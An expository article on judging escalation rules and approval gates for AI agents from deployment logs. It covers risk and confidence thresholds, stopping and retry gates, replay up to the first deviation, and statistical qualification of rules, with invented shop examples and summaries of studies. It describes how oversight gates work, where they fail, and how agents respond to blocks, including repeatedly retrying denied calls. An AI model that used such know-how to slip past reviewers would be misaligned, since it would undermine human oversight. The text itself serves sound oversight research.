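# Evaluating escalation and oversight policies for AI agents from logged deployment data

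## Escalation rules, deployment logs and the question asked of them

An escalation rule determines which of an AI agent's actions go to a reviewer. The usual rule applies a fixed threshold to either an estimate of the action's risk or the agent's confidence in its own work. A stricter threshold sends more actions to review, which takes more of the reviewers' time but lets fewer harmful actions take effect unreviewed.

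An organisation can test a different threshold by putting it into use, but as Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENT-RISK*, a live trial exposes users to the risk being assessed. The alternative is to use logs, the records of what the agent did under the rule already in force. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call this off-policy evaluation, which means estimating the results of one decision rule (the target rule) from data collected under another (the logging rule). The logs already exist, so no new data has to be collected, but they are lopsided because the logging rule sent dangerous-looking actions to reviewers and let the rest through.

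### Steps, scores and thresholds

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that plans and acts towards goals in a complex environment with little human input. Current agents run on a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats the process. The action may be a shell command, a database write, an email or a payment. Each decision point in the loop is a step, one recorded run from the task to the end is an episode, and everything recorded before a decision is its history. The software around the model can include an approval checkpoint, which holds a proposed action before it takes effect. Many escalation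 rules operate at such a checkpoint, though some apply only after the whole task is done.

A risk score is a number that rates how dangerous a proposed action is, with higher values for more dangerous actions. Hand-written rules can assign the score, or a second model can assign it after reading the action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) combines the two methods in a guard for coding agents. Fixed rules score the clear cases from 0 to 100, a language model scores the rest, and the guard escalates any action whose score reaches the threshold θ. Researchers also use risk scores to study agents. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model rated the risk of 998,481 sampled tool calls from 1 to 10. By its classifications, 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

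With a confidence score, the agent estimates the probability that its answer is right, and the rule escalates when the estimate is too low. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the best threshold for a simple case, in which escalating to a reviewer costs c_r in labour and a wrong action costs a larger amount, c_w. If the answer is right with probability p, acting without review costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, so escalating is cheaper whenever p < 1 − c_r/c_w. If a review costs €2 and a wrong action €40, the agent should escalate below 95% confidence.

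The formula requires calibrated confidence, meaning that about 95% of the answers the agent gives with 95% confidence are right. It also counts labour as the only cost of a reviewed action, which assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. An organisation can rarely rely on calibrated confidence or error-free review, so it has reason to look at what happened under the rules it has used.

Risk is no easier to measure reliably than confidence. Turan had a language model play three reviewers of different temperaments and label 125 actions. The reviewers agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the pragmatic one labeled 87 actions safe while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. This was a small test with simulated reviewers. A bad score makes for a bad escalation rule, but it does not by itself make the rule's results hard to estimate, as long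 as the log records the score the rule used.

### What happens to the run afterwards

Two rules with the same score and threshold can have quite different effects, depending on what happens to the agent's run after an escalation.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent finishes its work before anyone decides whether to review it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that audits patient records and returns a verdict with a stated confidence. The rule accepts confident verdicts and sends the others to a human reviewer, who in deployment is a clinician. Because the agent has already finished, the choice of confidence threshold cannot change the run. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production system with the same structure that triages content by quality. Items that score below a threshold pass automatically, and the rest go to people. The operators also audit a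 sample of the items that passed.

A stopping gate acts earlier, while the agent is still working, and ends the episode at the action it blocks. In *G-CARB* (2026), the gate lets the agent run until it first proposes an action that scores above the threshold, stops it before it executes that action, and hands control to a human or a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage). The agent's later steps never happen, whether they would have done harm or completed the task.

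A retry gate refuses the action and lets the agent carry on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in a commercial coding agent. A classifier model approves or blocks actions in place of a human. When it blocks an action, the system returns the denial to the agent with an instruction to find a safer path. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, the retry gate becomes a stopping gate, and the system stops the agent and turns to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

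Retry gates are the hardest rules to evaluate from logs because the agent reads the refusal, which affects its next proposal and everything after it. A log collected under a permissive rule doesn't show how the agent responds to a refusal. Human review can also change the rest of the run, even when it ends in approval, for instance if the reviewer adds a comment that the agent then reads. Chatrath and colleagues hold that saved runs are enough to compare rules that leave the run unchanged, but that rules that alter it require a fresh execution or a suitable simulation.

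The reviewer may be a model. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a separate agent can stand in for the user and approve or deny actions that cross the sandbox boundary (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, it can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. Anthropic says it built its own classifier because users accept 93% of manual prompts and over time stop paying close attention to them. A field named "approved" may therefore record a user's careful decision, a reflexive click or a model's output.

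### What a usable log holds

Kirgis and colleagues, writing about benchmarks, divide an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs, and they want the grader's decision and the reasons for it kept with the result. To evaluate an escalation rule, an analyst needs a few specific fields for every step, including the steps that went through without review. The running example is a shop whose agent answers customers and proposes refunds. The shop and its figures are invented.

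| Field | Entry for one refund (invented) | Use to the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action and history | Refund of €180; customer reports non-delivery | Comparing like cases with like |
| Score | 0.62, in the medium band | Working out what another threshold would do |
| Rule version | Version 7, which escalates 20% of medium-risk refunds | Gives the escalation probability |
| Escalation decision | Escalated | Separates reviewed from unreviewed cases |
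| Reviewer's verdict | Approved, by a person | Shows what the review consisted of |
| Later outcome | Carrier confirms delivery; refund was wrong | Measures harm |

The escalation probability, which statisticians call the propensity, is the chance that the logging rule escalates an action given its history. Some fields are redundant in some settings. Zhao and colleagues found that a replay of stopping gates did not need the recorded gate decisions, because anyone who knows a fixed rule and its inputs can recompute them. If the rule includes a random draw, as in the shop, the log has to include either the decision or the draw.

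The verdict is easy to confuse with the outcome, but a verdict exists only for actions that went to review, and the analyst needs an outcome for every action. If the shop discovered wrong refunds only when a reviewer looked, its unreviewed refunds would appear harmless. The log also has to link the steps of an episode. Anthropic had no reliable way to group requests on its public API into sessions, so in its study of autonomy it analyzed each of those tool calls in isolation. Such data can show how common risky calls are, but not what an agent did after a refusal.

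### Potential outcomes and policy value

Each refund has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if a reviewer sees it and Y(0) if it goes straight through, where 1 means harm and 0 means no harm. The log records only one of them, so the analyst can't calculate the effect of review, Y(1) − Y(0), for any single refund and tries to estimate average effects instead.

The average of most interest is the policy value: the mean outcome if a given rule applied to all episodes. ("Policy" is another word for the rule.) Where each episode has one decision, let A equal 1 when the rule π escalates and 0 when it does not. Then

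V(π) = E[ A × Y(1) + (1 − A) × Y(0) ],

where E is the average over all cases. The outcome can equally be task success or cost. Review load is the share of actions that the rule sends to reviewers, E[A], or simply their number. In an episode with many decisions, the outcome is that of the whole run with the rule in force at every step.

Estimating V(π) from the log for a rule that was not in force requires three assumptions. One is consistency, which means that the recorded outcome of a reviewed refund is its Y(1), and that of an unreviewed refund is its Y(0). Consistency requires "review" to mean the same thing for every refund. If some reviewers study the order history and others approve at a glance, the log records two different treatments as one.

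Exchangeability means that, among refunds with the same recorded history, those that went to review and those that did not would have had the same average outcome if treated the same way. When an episode has several decisions, the assumption must hold at each one and is called sequential exchangeability. It requires that, given the recorded history, escalation does not depend on unrecorded causes of the outcome. This assumption is constantly disputed in medicine because doctors record only some of their reasons for treating a patient. An escalation rule is software, so the organisation running it can know exactly what went into each decision. That advantage disappears if staff can also send refunds to review on an unrecorded hunch.

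Positivity requires that the logging rule had a non-zero chance of making each decision the target rule makes, given the same kind of history. Zhao and colleagues state a version for agent logs, which requires that any input the changed system would give the agent had some chance of occurring under the old system. A refusal message fails this test if the old rule never refused anything. A log from a plain threshold rule also fails it for many comparisons, because the rule never reviews an action below its threshold.

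### Ten thousand refunds

Wrong refunds are a realistic worry, since the costly actions that Kirgis and colleagues collect from agent logs include refunds and charges of more than double the correct amount. In the invented shop, the agent proposes 10,000 refunds, and a risk score sorts them into 7,000 low-risk, 2,500 medium-risk and 500 high-risk ones. The logging rule escalates refunds at random within each class, with probability 0.02 for low-risk, 0.20 for medium-risk and 0.90 for high-risk refunds. A refund is harmful if the shop pays money it did not owe. Without review, 0.5% of low-risk, 4% of medium-risk and 30% of high-risk refunds are harmful. Reviewers miss some harmful refunds, so with review the rates are still 0.2%, 1% and 5%. The expected counts are as follows.

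| Risk class | Reviewed | Harmful | Not reviewed | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 140 | 0.3 (0.2%) | 6,860 | 34.3 (0.5%) |
| Medium | 500 | 5.0 (1%) | 2,000 | 80.0 (4%) |
| High | 450 | 22.5 (5%) | 50 | 15.0 (30%) |
| All | 1,090 | 27.8 (2.5%) | 8,910 | 129.3 (1.5%) |

The logging rule's own results can be counted directly from the log. Its review load is 1,090 refunds, or 10.9%, and its policy value for harm is about 157 in 10,000, or 1.6%. Review lowers harm in every class, and in the high-risk class it cuts the rate to a sixth. But a manager who saw only the bottom row might conclude that review makes things worse, because about 2.5% of the reviewed refunds did harm, against 1.5% of the others.

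The reversal occurs because the two groups contain different mixes of cases. High-risk refunds make up 41% of the reviewed group and 0.6% of the unreviewed group, while low-risk refunds make up 13% and 77%. Even after review, a high-risk refund is ten times as likely to do harm as a low-risk refund that nobody checked. The raw comparison therefore compares riskier refunds that were reviewed with safer ones that were not. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. Patients who receive a drug may die more often than those who do not, because doctors give it to the sickest. Chatrath and colleagues likewise warn that the cases a rule sends to people may be systematically harder than the rest.

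If the manager acted on the raw figures and let the 450 reviewed high-risk refunds through without review, the shop could expect about 112 more harmful refunds. Comparing cases within each risk class avoids this mistake, and weighting each case by its escalation probability extends the idea to histories too varied to sort into three classes. Both methods need enough cases to compare, and only fifty high-risk refunds went unreviewed.

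The question is what harm and review load would have been under another threshold. Suppose the shop considers a plain threshold that sends every medium- and high-risk refund to review. From the recorded scores, the load would be 3,000 refunds, or 30%. Harm is harder to estimate because 2,000 of the medium-risk refunds and 50 of the high-risk ones went through without a reviewer, so the log lacks their outcomes under review. If the agent could also respond to a refusal by proposing a smaller sum or a voucher, those new proposals would need scores too, and the recorded scores would no longer be enough to calculate the load.

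## Review of finished work: testing thresholds on saved runs

Logs are most informative when the agent finishes its work before the escalation rule is applied. Suppose the shop has a second agent that settles disputed claims. It reads the file and returns a verdict of "pay" or "refuse" with a stated confidence. Verdicts with confidence at or above a threshold θ take effect, and the others go to a reviewer.

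The threshold θ cannot change a finished run, so the analyst can test every threshold on the same saved runs. The analyst runs the agent once on each case and stores the verdict, the stated confidence and whether the verdict was right. The analyst can then sort the stored runs into accepted and reviewed cases for as many values of θ as the data contain, without running the agent again. The saved runs supply Y(0), the outcome without review, for every case, including those that a given threshold would send to review.

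As with the refunds, the analyst needs the outcome of every case. Benchmarks include the correct answers, but the shop would have to wait until the facts of each claim were known, or pay experts to grade accepted verdicts as well as reviewed ones. The shop would also have to keep the agent's original verdict in its log whenever a reviewer overturned it.

### The reliability formula

Chatrath and colleagues call their framework READY, for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. They define reliability as the chance that the agent and the reviewers together bring a case to a successful end:

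R(θ) = c(θ) × a(θ) + (1 − c(θ)) × h(θ).

Here c is the share of cases the rule accepts, a is the success rate among accepted cases, and h is the success rate among reviewed cases once the reviewer has finished. This is the policy value V(π) with success as the outcome, and 1 − c is the review load.

Suppose the shop has saved runs for 1,000 claims (the figures are again invented).

| Stated confidence | Claims | Agent's verdict right |
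|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 600 | 570 (95%) |
| 70% to 89% | 250 | 200 (80%) |
| Below 70% | 150 | 60 (40%) |

Without review, the agent is right on 830 of 1,000 claims, or 83%. With the threshold θ at 70%, the shop accepts 850 verdicts, of which 770 are right, and sends 150 to review. If reviewers settle 90% of those correctly, they add 135 correct verdicts, raising reliability to 90.5%. With θ at 90%, the shop accepts 600 verdicts, of which 570 are right, and reviews 400. At the same reviewer accuracy, 360 of those are settled correctly, and reliability is 93%. A shop that wanted 90% reliability would choose the lower threshold and review 15% of its claims.

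Now suppose reviewers are right only 80% of the time. Both thresholds then give exactly 89%, which is below the target. Raising θ from 70% to 90% sends the middle group to reviewers, who do no better on it than the agent did, so the shop pays for 250 more reviews without improving accuracy.

The saved runs are identical in the two calculations. They determine c and a, but h has to come from somewhere else, because nobody reviewed these claims. Nor is h a single number. If reviewers settle 70% of the low-confidence claims and 95% of the middle group, h is 70% with the lower threshold and about 86% with the higher one, since the higher threshold also sends them easier claims. Reliability is then 87.5% with the lower threshold and just over 91% with the higher one. (Reviewers may also do worse as their load grows.)

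An organisation can measure h by having people review a sample of the saved cases that includes enough from each range of confidence. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lists what to record, including how often reviewers accept a machine error, how often they change an output that was right, and how many cases they leave unresolved. The organisation can instead assume a value for h and state that assumption with the result.

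### Sixteen agents and 750 clinical audits

Chatrath and colleagues took the second approach. Their patient-record audits come from the benchmark CliniCARE-Bench. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the patient's baseline creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) and the time of the scan, apply the clinical criteria to later readings, and cite its evidence. Its verdict is yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate".

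Sixteen agent systems each worked through all 750 cases, for a total of 12,000 runs. No clinician reviewed any of them. The researchers assumed that review produces the right verdict 90% of the time, regardless of which cases the rule sends to review. Under that assumption, no threshold in the study could raise reliability above 90%, because even the agents' most confident verdicts were right less than 90% of the time.

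With a target of 76%, two systems of almost equal accuracy needed different amounts of review. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of audits without review and needed people to check 39.2% of them. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 72.5% and needed people to check 29.6%, which is 96 fewer reviews per thousand audits.

The gap comes from how well each system's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Confidence scores with no information give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Sonnet 5 scored 0.681 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.601. On the half of the cases where each system's stated confidence was highest, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time.

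To allow for chance, the researchers chose thresholds that reached 81% on the cases used to choose them, five points above the target. According to the formula, both systems would have needed to send nearly half of their cases for review to reach 81% if those cases had been picked at random. Ranking by confidence reduced the share sent for review by around 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and around 8 for GPT-5.4.

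A system can rank its answers well by confidence and still be badly calibrated. If it stated 99% whenever it was right and 98% whenever it was wrong, its calibration would be poor, but a threshold between the two values would catch every error. The cost formula p < 1 − c_r/c_w needs calibrated confidence because it sets the threshold without using results. A sweep over saved runs finds the threshold from the results, so only the order of the confidence values matters. Ranking also had little relation to accuracy across the sixteen systems, with a correlation of −0.12 between accuracy and AUROC.

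A good ranking does not help much if the scores are too coarse. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five distinct confidence values, and a threshold can't separate cases with the same value. At the 76% target, the only threshold that met the requirement sent every case to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC, 0.711, but needed review of 61.9% of cases, against 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, which had the same accuracy and a worse ranking. Qwen had no usable threshold near the target, so the rule overshot it and reached 87.4%. Reviewing a random subset of tied cases would allow review loads in between, but the study's rules did not do this.

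Overshooting also affects the comparison between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, since their rules reached different reliabilities on the test cases, 85.6% and 82.8%. The researchers also report the lowest review rate at which each system achieved a given reliability on those cases. For 80% reliability, that rate was 12.0% for Sonnet 5 and 29.3% for GPT-5.4, so the advantage of the better ranking is larger at equal reliability than in the headline figures.

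The assumption about reviewers matters at least as much. The researchers repeated the whole procedure with other values of h, and at the 76% target the two systems needed these shares of review:

| Assumed success of review | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

If review always works, the two systems are nearly equal. If it works 80% of the time, review alone can't reach the 81% target set for the thresholds, so the accepted verdicts have to make up the difference, and the quality of the ranking becomes decisive. Across targets from 71% or lower up to 85%, lowering the assumed success rate of review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases under review from 53.0% to 76.3%, even though the agents hadn't changed. An organisation that doesn't know how good its reviewers are therefore can't work out its review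 load from saved runs, however many it has.

Saved runs can also test rules that are not plain thresholds. As a control, the researchers tried sending every "indeterminate" verdict to review regardless of confidence. They expected this to waste reviewers' time because an indeterminate verdict can be correct, but it needed slightly less review on average than the plain threshold (48.9% against 53.0%). Indeterminate verdicts were right 49% of the time and definite ones 76%, so the type of verdict was a useful sign of error.

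### Why the chosen threshold looks too good

A sweep produces one reliability estimate per threshold, and each estimate is partly luck. If the analyst picks the threshold that requires the least oversight among those whose estimates reach the target, the choice favours thresholds whose reliability was overestimated. Suppose ten thresholds all have a true reliability of 75%, the target is 77%, and each threshold has 375 test cases. Each has about a one in five chance of appearing to meet the target. If the ten estimates were independent, the chance that at least one appeared to meet it would be nearly nine in ten. In a real sweep, neighbouring thresholds share most of their cases, so their estimates are correlated and the bias is smaller, but it still favours overestimates.

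The standard remedy is to choose thresholds on one set of cases and test them on another. Chatrath and colleagues randomly split their 750 cases into a development half and a qualification half. They chose each threshold on the development half, then applied it unchanged to the qualification half. A rule qualified only if the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability reached the target. To compute this bound, they found the lowest success rate reasonably consistent with the number of accepted verdicts and the number of those that were right, then substituted it for a in the reliability formula. They left h at the assumed 90%, so the bound doesn't account for the possibility that this assumption about reviewers is wrong.

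This test is hard to pass without a margin. The researchers tried 31 targets on each of the sixteen systems, which gave 496 frozen rules. When they chose thresholds that only just reached the target on the development half, 46% of the rules qualified. Adding a five-point margin raised this to 95% but required more review.

GLM-5.2 failed even with the margin. Its rule sent 10.9% of cases to review, the lowest share of any system. Its estimated reliability on the qualification half was 76.2%, just over the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%, which fell short. Perfect reviewers would not have changed the result, because 89% of the cases never reached them. A manager who saw only the point estimate would have picked this system because it needed the least review.

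Because nobody observed the reviewers, the researchers also computed the lowest h at which each frozen rule would still qualify, which was about 68% for Sonnet 5 and 80% for GPT-5.4. These are probably the most practical numbers in the study, since an organisation can later compare them with a measurement of its own reviewers. The bounds have a small flaw because they treat the share of accepted cases as exactly known. A fresh sample would give a slightly different share, and according to the paper's own description of the method, the bound should include this variation. The omission hardly matters for the two systems compared here, because the accuracy of their accepted verdicts was close to the assumed 90%.

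The qualification half can be used only once. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* forbids relaxing a threshold after seeing the test errors, and treats a system as unqualified if no threshold meets the requirements. Chatrath and colleagues likewise require new held-out cases after any change to a rule. Their 95% figure also applies to each rule separately. If sixteen systems all fell just short of a target and their tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 56%. An organisation that then bought whichever system passed would again be choosing by luck.

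### Testing many rules on the same pilot data

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, deal with this by testing all the candidate rules together. In the workflow they study, one model generates an answer and a second model, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. If the score is too low, the first model revises its answer. Each candidate rule sets a score threshold s and a limit of m rounds. The workflow releases the first answer that scores at least s within m rounds, and otherwise passes the task to a human expert. Sending every task to an expert is always available as a fallback.

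An analyst who stores all the rounds of each run can test every rule on the same saved runs, by cutting each run off where a given rule would have stopped. This works because the verifier's feedback doesn't depend on the threshold, so the rounds are identical under any two rules until one of them releases an answer.

Raising the threshold never releases more answers, but Cho and Sun prove that it doesn't always lower the error rate among those released. Waiting for a higher score can mean releasing a different answer to the same question, and the later answer may be worse. The organisation therefore has to check each candidate threshold rather than assume that a stricter one is safer.

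In the pilot, each new task gets one of the thresholds at random, and the workflow runs until an answer passes or the rounds run out. An expert grades every answer that passes, and the pilot ends after a fixed number of grades, n. If an answer first passes in round three, its grade counts for every rule with that threshold and a limit of three rounds or more. The grade doesn't generally count for other thresholds, because a different answer might have passed first.

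For each rule, the analyst then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were α, the highest tolerable rate. The procedure approves the rule if its p-value is small enough. The cut-off has to allow for the number of candidate rules. Cho and Sun use a weighted version of Holm's method, a standard correction for multiple tests. It gives each rule a fixed share of the permitted risk δ, starts with the rule that has the strongest evidence, and stops at the first rule that fails. With three thresholds, ten rounds, α = 5% and δ = 10%, a rule that allows all ten rounds is certain of approval if its p-value is at most 0.011. Reaching that p-value takes 88 graded answers with no errors, whereas 45 would be enough if the rule were the only candidate.

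The organisation picks the approved rule with the highest estimated share of released answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate among the answers this rule releases is no higher than α. This guarantee holds even though the organisation uses the same pilot data to test the rules and choose among them. The correction keeps the chance of approving any rule whose true error rate exceeds α to at most δ, and if no such rule is approved, every possible choice has an error rate of at most α.

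The guarantee covers only released answers. It makes no assumption about h, so it gives no reliability figure for the whole system, including the experts. It requires that the tasks be independent and come from the same population the workflow will face later, and that the models stay fixed. An ordinary deployment log lacks the necessary grades for released answers if experts saw only the escalated tasks.

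A rule can also meet the guarantee while automating little of the work. Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports from a benchmark called MultiHiertt, with α at 5% and δ at 10%. They graded responses using the benchmark's answers and a corrected automatic grader, and settled ambiguous cases themselves, so no working experts took part. Over 30 repetitions, the selected rules released an average of 2.5% of held-out answers with 1,000 grades and 24.2% with 5,000. About 1.2% of released answers were wrong in both cases.

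The workflow was equally capable throughout. The rule behind nearly all of this automation required a perfect score of 1.00 and allowed ten rounds, and it released 25% of the held-out answers whenever the procedure approved it. With 1,000 grades, the procedure approved the rule in 3 of 30 repetitions and sent everything to experts in the other 27. With 5,000 grades, it approved the rule in 29. The procedure needs so many grades partly because of the random assignment of thresholds. The lower thresholds pass far more answers than 1.00 does, so experts spend most of their time grading answers from rules that turn out to be unsafe.

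The number of grades needed depends mainly on the distance between a rule's true error rate and α. Halving that distance roughly quadruples the number, and Cho and Sun prove that no other procedure can avoid this relationship. In their simulations, reaching 90% automation with 90% probability took 600 grades when the best rule's error rate was five percentage points below α and 16,300 when it was one point below.

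On a subset of 1,676 harder questions, the same perfect-score rule had an error rate of about 1.5% in the calibration data. With 800 grades, the procedure approved nothing in 30 repetitions when the limit was 5%, but approved the rule in 22 of 30 when the limit was 10%.

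## Review during the work: replaying an episode until the rules differ

A gate that acts during the run can change everything the agent does after the first block, so the analyst can't reuse whole episodes, as was possible with the claims agent. The steps before that block are still usable. Replay means applying the target rule to the recorded inputs, one step at a time, to find where it would have acted differently. Zhao and colleagues call the first such step the first deviation, and what the target rule does there determines how much the analyst can learn about the episode from the log.

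### The first deviation

The example is an invented episode of four actions with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The logging rule let every action run, and the target rule is a gate that blocks any action scoring above θ = 0.94. Both rules allow the first action, so the agent would have seen the same result and proposed the same second action under either one. Both rules allow that action too. The first deviation is at the third action, which the logging rule allowed and the target rule blocks. The analyst can't learn anything about the target rule from the recorded fourth action, because the agent proposed it after seeing the result of an action that the gate would have blocked.

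Replay software has the same limit. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a testing tool that stores the output of each call in an agent's run and returns those outputs in order when developers run changed code. If the changed code makes more or fewer calls than the original run, the stored outputs no longer match the calls and the tool raises an error.

Replay divides the log into three groups. In agreeing episodes, the two rules make the same decision at every step. In stopped episodes, the target rule ends the run at the first deviation. In continuing episodes, the agent carries on after the first deviation, usually because the target rule refuses the action without ending the run. The probability of harm under the target rule is the sum of a term for each group:

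P_new(harm) = P_log(harm and agree) + E_log[ b(h) × 1{stop} ] + P_new(harm and continue).

P_log and E_log are a probability and an average under the logging rule, and P_new is a probability under the target rule. The indicator 1{stop} is 1 for a stopped episode and 0 otherwise. The function b(h) is the probability of harm that the organisation assigns to an episode the gate stops after history h. It is usually 1 if the agent had already done harm by then and 0 otherwise.

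Suppose the shop has logged 1,000 episodes of its refund agent without any gate (the figures are invented). In 800 episodes, no score exceeds 0.94, and the agent did harm in 12 of them. In the other 200, at least one score exceeds 0.94. The agent did harm before the first such score in 10 of these and only after it in another 60. The harm rate without a gate is therefore 82 in 1,000, or 8.2%. A gate that stops the agent at the first score above 0.94 would leave the 12 harmful episodes in which it never triggers and the 10 in which harm came before the stop, which is 2.2% of the total.

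With a retry gate, the same 22 episodes are harmful, but 190 are unresolved, because nobody knows what the agent would have done after the refusal. The analyst can still calculate worst-case bounds by counting every unresolved episode first as harmless and then as harmful. This gives a range from 2.2% to 21.2%. On this evidence the retry gate might remove most of the harm or more than double it. (Additional assumptions can narrow such bounds, at the price of having to defend them.)

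### The assumptions behind replay

The formula holds only if the gate is the only thing that changes, so the model, the tools, the users and the software that runs the model must all behave as they did when the log was made. If the shop's model supplier updated the model without notice, the recorded steps would come from a different agent than the one now running. The shop's customers would probably also behave differently if they learned which refund requests now pass.

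Until the first block, the agent must also act as it would with no gate in place, so its prompt cannot mention the gate.

The organisation declares the value of a stop, b(h), and a log without stops can't confirm it. Zhao and colleagues count a stopped episode as a failed task, keep any harm done before the stop and assume that no harm follows. That assumption may be wrong if the agent leaves a job half done. For example, stopping an agent after it has cancelled a customer's order but before it has issued the refund does some harm.

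Finally, the analyst must be able to recompute both rules' decisions from the recorded inputs, including any random draw. Under these assumptions, the log and the declared value of a stop are enough to evaluate a stopping gate, even though the log contains no stopped episodes.

### Why the log must come from the more permissive rule

The analyst can cut a full-length run off wherever a stopping gate would have ended it, as with the stored rounds in Cho and Sun's workflow. Goel, Dann and Brunskill (2017) used this fact in *Sample Efficient Policy Search for Optimal Stopping Domains* to evaluate every candidate stopping rule on one set of full-length runs. In the four-action example, the analyst can read from a single record that a gate at 0.15 stops at the second action, a gate at 0.94 stops at the third, and a gate at 0.98 never stops.

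Replay doesn't work in reverse, from a stricter stopping gate to a looser one. If a stopping gate at 0.15 had been in force, the record would end at the second action. An analyst testing 0.94 would need the agent's next action, which was never taken. Loosening a stopping gate therefore produces a continuing episode wherever the old gate stopped the run at an action that the new gate would allow.

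Zhao and colleagues therefore advise organisations to log under the most permissive gate that is still safe. An organisation that has always used a strict gate, perhaps because its agent handles dangerous actions, has the least evidence about what would happen if it relaxed the gate.

The first test of replay used a sandbox where agents did coding tasks by running commands. A small model scored each proposed command, an automatic gate applied the threshold, and no human reviewed anything. Harm meant an executed command that broke one of four rules, for instance by using the network or changing files outside the permitted folders. A second test simulated airline bookings, where harm meant a booking change that broke the airline's written policy. All the agents came from the Qwen family of open-weight models, and none was trying to evade oversight.

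Replay of 1,000 logged sandbox episodes without a gate predicted that a stopping gate at 0.94 would leave harm in 3.9% of episodes. In 1,000 live runs with the gate, the rate was 3.0%, within the three-percentage-point margin the researchers had set in advance. In the airline setting, replay predicted a rate of 46.3% and the live rate was 46.2%, compared with 51.2% without a gate. The airline test is weaker evidence than the close match suggests, because a three-point margin is wide for a gate whose whole effect was five points.

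The live runs do not test the assumption that stopping is harmless, because the researchers made the same assumption in those runs. The gate stopped 372 of the 1,000 logged sandbox episodes before any harm. If each of those led to harm later with probability p, the total harm rate would be 3.9% + 37.2% × p, which reaches 10% when p is about 16%.

### Recording when the harm happened

Many logs record whether an episode did harm but not at which step. This is enough to calculate harm under the logging rule, but not under a stopping gate, which prevents only harm that comes after the stop. In the four-action example, the gate would prevent harm at the fourth action but not at the second, and a log with one harm flag per episode has the same entry in both cases.

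In the shop, 70 of the 200 episodes with a high score did harm. If the log doesn't record when the harm happened, the gate might have prevented all 70 cases or none of them, and the 2.2% estimate becomes a range from 1.2% to 8.2%. Logging more episodes would not narrow the range, because each new harmful episode would be missing the same information.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of this gap on 300 sandbox episodes. They calculated the lowest harm ceiling they could certify for a stopping gate, meaning a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on harm. With a record of harm at each step, they counted 12 harmful episodes and certified a ceiling of 6.4%. Without it, they had to count all 37 episodes that might have been harmful under the gate, and the ceiling rose to 15.9%. An organisation with a limit of 10% would have approved the gate only with the step-by-step record. In a second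 log of 1,000 episodes, the ceiling was 5.1% with the record and 11.1% without it.

An organisation can sometimes reconstruct the missing field. In the airline setting, the database's state depended only on the agent's recorded tool calls, so the researchers reran their harm checker on those calls and recovered the timing in all 1,200 episodes.

### What agents do after a refusal

Researchers often test guards on recordings made without them. *SafeMCP* (2026) uses this method for most of the guards it compares on the ToolEmu benchmark. The agent first worked through all 144 cases with no guard, and the researchers then measured how well each guard detected risk in the unsafe recordings and how much it would have interfered with the safe ones. This is a reasonable test of detection, but it does not measure how much harm an agent does under a retry gate, since none of the recordings contains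 a refusal. Ray (2026) shows formally in *What Can Be Enforced?* that once blocking affects what the agent proposes next, recordings made without a gate do not necessarily reveal the trade-off between safety and usefulness when a gate is present.

The gap matters more because agents don't respond to refusals in a predictable way. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), agents answered questions using a search tool that could refuse when it had no relevant passage. On unanswerable questions, the tool's refusal raised the rate at which agents declined to answer. The rate rose from 24.4% to 83.7% for three of the models, but only from 1.4% to 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. An analyst who had seen only the first three models would have greatly overestimated how often the other two decline after a refusal.

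The refusal message also affects what the agent does next, so the analyst has to treat its wording as part of the rule. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compares a guard that simply denies a tool call with one that also gives feedback. Without feedback, agents often repeated the same call, and one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct denied actions. Across all the models, feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. With feedback, agents later completed 9.1% of denied actions by meeting the missing requirement, such as getting the user's confirmation, compared with 5.5% without feedback.

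The retry limit is also part of the rule. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, an episode ends and counts as unsuccessful if the guard approves nothing within a fixed number of attempts.

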